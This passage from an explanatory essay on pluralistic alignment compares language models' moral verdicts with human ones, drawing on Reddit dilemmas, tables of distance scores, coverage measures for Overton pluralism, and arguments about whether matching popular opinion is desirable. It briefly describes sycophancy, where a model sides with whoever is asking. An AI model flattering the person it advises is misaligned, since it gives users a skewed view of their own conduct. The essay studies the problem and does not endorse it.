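In both rows, the model answers "acceptable" ten percentage points more often than people do. KL and Jensen-Shannon give the second model a worse score because it makes a very rare verdict eleven times as common. The plain gap is easier to interpret for a researcher who wants to know how many users would hear a different verdict, but KL suits one who wants rare views to stay rare.

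### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain gap to compare ten language models with users of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters usually label their reply NTA ("not the asshole") or YTA ("you're the asshole") and explain why.

The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and kept the replies with one of these two labels. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral retelling, then asked it three times whether the retelling looked like a post from the forum. They kept the 7.2% that it never flagged, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma.

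The posts were rewritten to make it harder for models to recall the forum's verdict from their training data and to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. On the original posts, the KL divergence was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator, but above 0.35 when more than 90% opposed them. After rewriting, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. Real users tell their own side of the story, so a model's advice to them may be further from the commenters' verdicts than the study's main results suggest.

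Each model judged a dilemma once for every human verdict, so a dilemma with 32 comments got 32 separate calls. The prompt asked for "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and a short rationale. The table gives the average gap at two sampling temperatures, with two simple baselines added for comparison:

| Source of the verdicts | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
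| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| "Council" that pools the models' verdicts | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Baseline: always the commenters' majority verdict | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Baseline: always an even split | 0.25 | 0.25 |

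The dataset has 323 or 324 dilemmas at each of five levels of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so both baselines are off by 0.25 on average if agreement is spread evenly within each level. OpenAI's models were therefore about as close to the commenters as a rule that always answers 50/50, and the other seven models did worse. The models also failed to beat the baselines when they were given an age and gender to speak for (0.27 to 0.29, depending on how the researchers chose the personas).

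A baseline that always gives the majority verdict is off by about 0.05 where people nearly all agree and by 0.45 where they are most divided. A baseline that splits its verdicts evenly has the opposite pattern of errors. Like the majority baseline, the models were close to people at 90–100% agreement but further off on the most divided dilemmas, where the gap was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the council. With 32 verdicts on each side, chance would account for only about 0.10 of that gap. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how to allocate scarce organs, also found that models can look aligned in clear cases and diverge sharply in contested ones.

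Russo and colleagues explain that the models often defaulted to one verdict. They can't have done so every time, since a model that gives a single verdict on an evenly divided dilemma is off by 0.50. According to Russo and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the default was usually "acceptable". It is unclear whether the commenters leaned the same way overall, because the preprint gives 63% NTA and 27% YTA and the published version reverses the figures.

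All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. *SimBench*, which also includes moral dilemmas, found a similar weakness on questions that people disagree about.

### The values behind the verdicts

The study also compared the reasons that people and models gave. Software extracted 3,783 different expressions of value from the rationales, and the researchers reduced these to 60 values, such as autonomy, honesty and tradition. The ten values that models invoked most made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine values were on both lists, but models relied on them far more heavily. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's, and care for 12.7% and 3.9%.

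These figures imply a TVD of at least 0.46 between the two distributions of values, well above the average gap between the verdicts. A model can reach the same verdict as most people for a much narrower set of reasons, and a score based on verdicts alone won't show this. Part of the difference may come from the format, since the prompt asked models for a concise rationale while commenters could write whatever they liked.

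To widen the range, Russo and colleagues counted how often people invoke each value on a given topic, drew a different random profile of values for each call, and told the model to judge by that profile. The average gap fell from 0.22 for the council to 0.08, and on 300 new dilemmas from 0.24 to 0.11. Randomness alone can't explain this, because it would produce an even split and a gap of 0.25. The profiles must have made verdicts vary more on the dilemmas that divide people than on the others.

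One result looks too good, though. The gap on the most divided dilemmas reportedly fell to 0.05. Even if a model's underlying probability exactly matched the commenters' share, sampling error over 32 independent calls would produce an average gap of about 0.07 when commenters are evenly split.

### Whose verdicts?

Suppose 80% of a forum's commenters find an act acceptable, but only 60% of a national sample do. A model that calls it acceptable 75% of the time is 0.05 from the forum and 0.15 from the national sample. Because the two groups are 0.20 apart, no model can be closer than 0.10 to both.

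Forum users probably differ from other people. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave 135 dilemmas from the same forum to 2,159 paid participants, who each judged two. Some participants then learned how the forum had voted. Among these, 27.3% of those in the forum's minority changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 7.9% of those in its majority and 15.9% overall. These rates imply that about 41% of the first verdicts were on the forum's minority side. If the participants had divided as the forum did, the figure would have been nearer to a third, judging by the range of dilemmas the researchers selected. This rough estimate suggests that the paid participants often judged the dilemmas differently from the forum's users.

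Forum verdicts also aren't independent, because users can read earlier comments before writing their own. In the experiment, seeing only the percentages, with no arguments, tripled the rate at which participants changed or weakened their judgments, from 5.3% to 15.9%. An early majority on a forum may therefore grow partly because people can see it. Counting upvotes would make this worse because they tend to accumulate on the majority side, so Chen and colleagues counted comments instead.

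Even with the same comments, *p* depends on how researchers treat the forum's less common labels. Chen and colleagues count "everyone is at fault" as a verdict against the person asking and "no one is at fault" as a verdict in their favour, while Russo and colleagues drop both labels.

A national sample avoids some of these difficulties. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* followed its forum analysis with a study of 510 Americans from a census-stratified sample, who described times when they had worried about being in the wrong. Other participants then judged these accounts. Because both the dilemmas and the judges differ from the forum's, a model's score on these accounts wouldn't be comparable with its score on forum posts. To isolate the effect of the reference group, researchers would need both groups to judge the same dilemmas.

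### When one answer presents several views

An AI adviser can describe several moral views in one reply instead of giving a verdict. Researchers can then measure whether the reply includes the views that people hold, and whether it gives a correct impression of how common each view is.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish two corresponding aims. A model is **Overton-pluralistic** if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The "Overton window" is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) An answer is reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or if significant numbers of people would agree with it. A model is **distributionally pluralistic** if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. All the distances in earlier sections measure distributional pluralism.

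Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure the first. If *W(x)* is the set of reasonable views on question *x*, a reply's coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of views in } W(x) \text{ that the reply represents}}{\text{number of views in } W(x)}$$

The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote an opinion on three questions, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well replies from eight models represented their own view. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

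The eight models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Coverage was still only 0.687 when a view counted as covered if any of the models represented it. A second score weights each view by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, a reply that covers two of six views has an unweighted score of 0.33, but its weighted score is 0.66 if 61% of people hold one of those views and 5% hold the other. Seven of the eight models had weighted scores below 0.524, the score for a hypothetical reply that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

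Neither score measures whether a reply gives each view space in proportion to its support. A reply that gave all six views on gun control equal space could score 1 on both, yet a reader might think the views are equally common. One view has 61% support, so a distribution that gave each view a one-sixth share would be at least 0.44 from people's by TVD.

Coverage also rises whenever a reply adds another view from the list, and it doesn't fall when a reply adds views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends also checking that people actually support the views in a reply or regard them as defensible. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding genuine views has drawbacks too, since including one group's perspective can lower another group's approval of the reply, and longer replies are harder to read.

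### Turning prose into shares

Computing a distance from prose requires a set of numbers, and getting them takes several decisions:

1. List the possible positions.
2. Decide which of them each text takes.
3. Give each position a weight.
4. Add up the weights over all the texts and rescale them to sum to one.

For the second step, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) prompts a language model to sort each reply into "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The score still depends on how the "both" replies are counted. Suppose 40 of 100 replies say yes, 20 say no and 40 give both sides. Splitting each "both" evenly gives 60% yes, while dropping them gives 67%. If 60% of people say yes, the distance is 0 under the first rule and 0.07 under the second.

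Weights within a single reply are more subjective. One coder might read "Most people would call this wrong, though some would disagree" as 70/30 and another as 90/10. That difference of 0.20 is as large as model A's TVD from the residents on the Sunday traffic question. Counting sentences is more consistent, but an unusual view may take up more sentences only because it needs more explanation.

Coders also make plain mistakes. If a coder gets a share *e* of two-way verdicts wrong, in either direction, a true share *q* appears as

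$$q' = (1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q)$$

As with free-text survey answers, such mistakes can make a model that always gives one verdict look closer to people than it is. They can also create a false gap. If 90% of people and 90% of the model's replies say "acceptable", a coder with a 10% error rate will label only 82% of the replies that way. Coding people's texts with the same tool removes the false gap if the error rate, *e*, is the same for both. But it also multiplies every real gap by 1 − 2*e*, which in this example shrinks it to 80% of its size. Researchers who have hand-coded a sample can estimate *e* and divide the measured gap by 1 − 2*e* to correct for this.

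Commenters on the Reddit forum label their own verdicts, so researchers don't have to infer them. Russo and colleagues did have to code the values in their study. Their first automatic grouping had a silhouette score of 0.09, where 1 means cleanly separated groups. A language model and five people then reorganised the groups, and four of the five arrived at the same 60 values. The percentages for each value depend on those choices. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoid many of these choices by asking people directly whether a reply represents them.

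Once the coding is done, researchers can report coverage and distance together, as *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) does for book reviews. With a different persona in each prompt, Gemini 2.5 covered 98.0% of the topics that human reviewers raised, though in slightly different proportions (a Jensen-Shannon score of 0.11). It covered a considerably smaller share of the reviewers' overall perspectives, meaning the combinations of topics in a review.

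Both measures also depend on what the user has told the model. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks crowd answers into separate claims and checks which ones a model's reply includes. Models included fewer claims after the user revealed a belief. A model tested only on neutral questions may therefore look more even-handed than it is in use.

### Is matching people a good aim?

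The best reason to want a match is that people take other people's opinions seriously. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, percentages alone changed some verdicts. The percentages came from real forum verdicts, but invented ones might well have had a similar effect. An adviser that claims everyone takes the same side on an evenly divided question could therefore move many users towards that side without giving them a reason. Comparing its claims with survey results would expose this. Reporting the share of people who hold each view also helps with false balance, where a reply makes a fringe view look as common as a mainstream one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each view alongside its content, although they note that models at the time struggled to do so.

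The main objection is that a popular view can be wrong. In a society where 80% of people approved of slavery, a model with a perfect score would defend it in four answers out of five, and a model that always condemned it would have a distance of 0.80. The distance formula doesn't account for whether an answer is right. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model gives common views more often even when they are harmful, and suggest restricting it to reasonable answers. But someone would then have to decide which answers are reasonable, because the score doesn't show that.

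There are also doubts about whether a model should match people's opinions. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that it is unclear which population a model should match, and that existing distributions of opinion change over time and partly reflect structural inequalities. Matching these distributions can make a model look neutral while it reproduces those inequalities. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* observes that the studies that compare models with survey results don't argue that the human distribution is neutral.

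Matching by repeated sampling has another drawback when a model gives advice. If 60% of people find an act acceptable, a perfectly matched model tells six in ten users who describe the same situation that they did nothing wrong, and tells the other four that they did. The answers are representative as a set, but the verdict each user receives is random. A single reply that explains both views and roughly how many people hold each would give every user the same information.

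Russo and colleagues tried part of this by merging several value profiles into one rationale, without stating any shares. A hundred people each compared five merged rationales with ordinary ones. They rated the merged versions more pluralistic, at 4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. The paper reports this preference as statistically significant, but 258 choices out of 500 is well within chance.

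It is reasonable to require that an adviser's claims about what people believe match survey results, because surveys can show those claims to be false, but matching is a poor requirement for the adviser's own moral verdicts. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction when they recommend that AI systems summarise how divided people are and how certain each side is, without treating popularity or certainty as a sign of being right.
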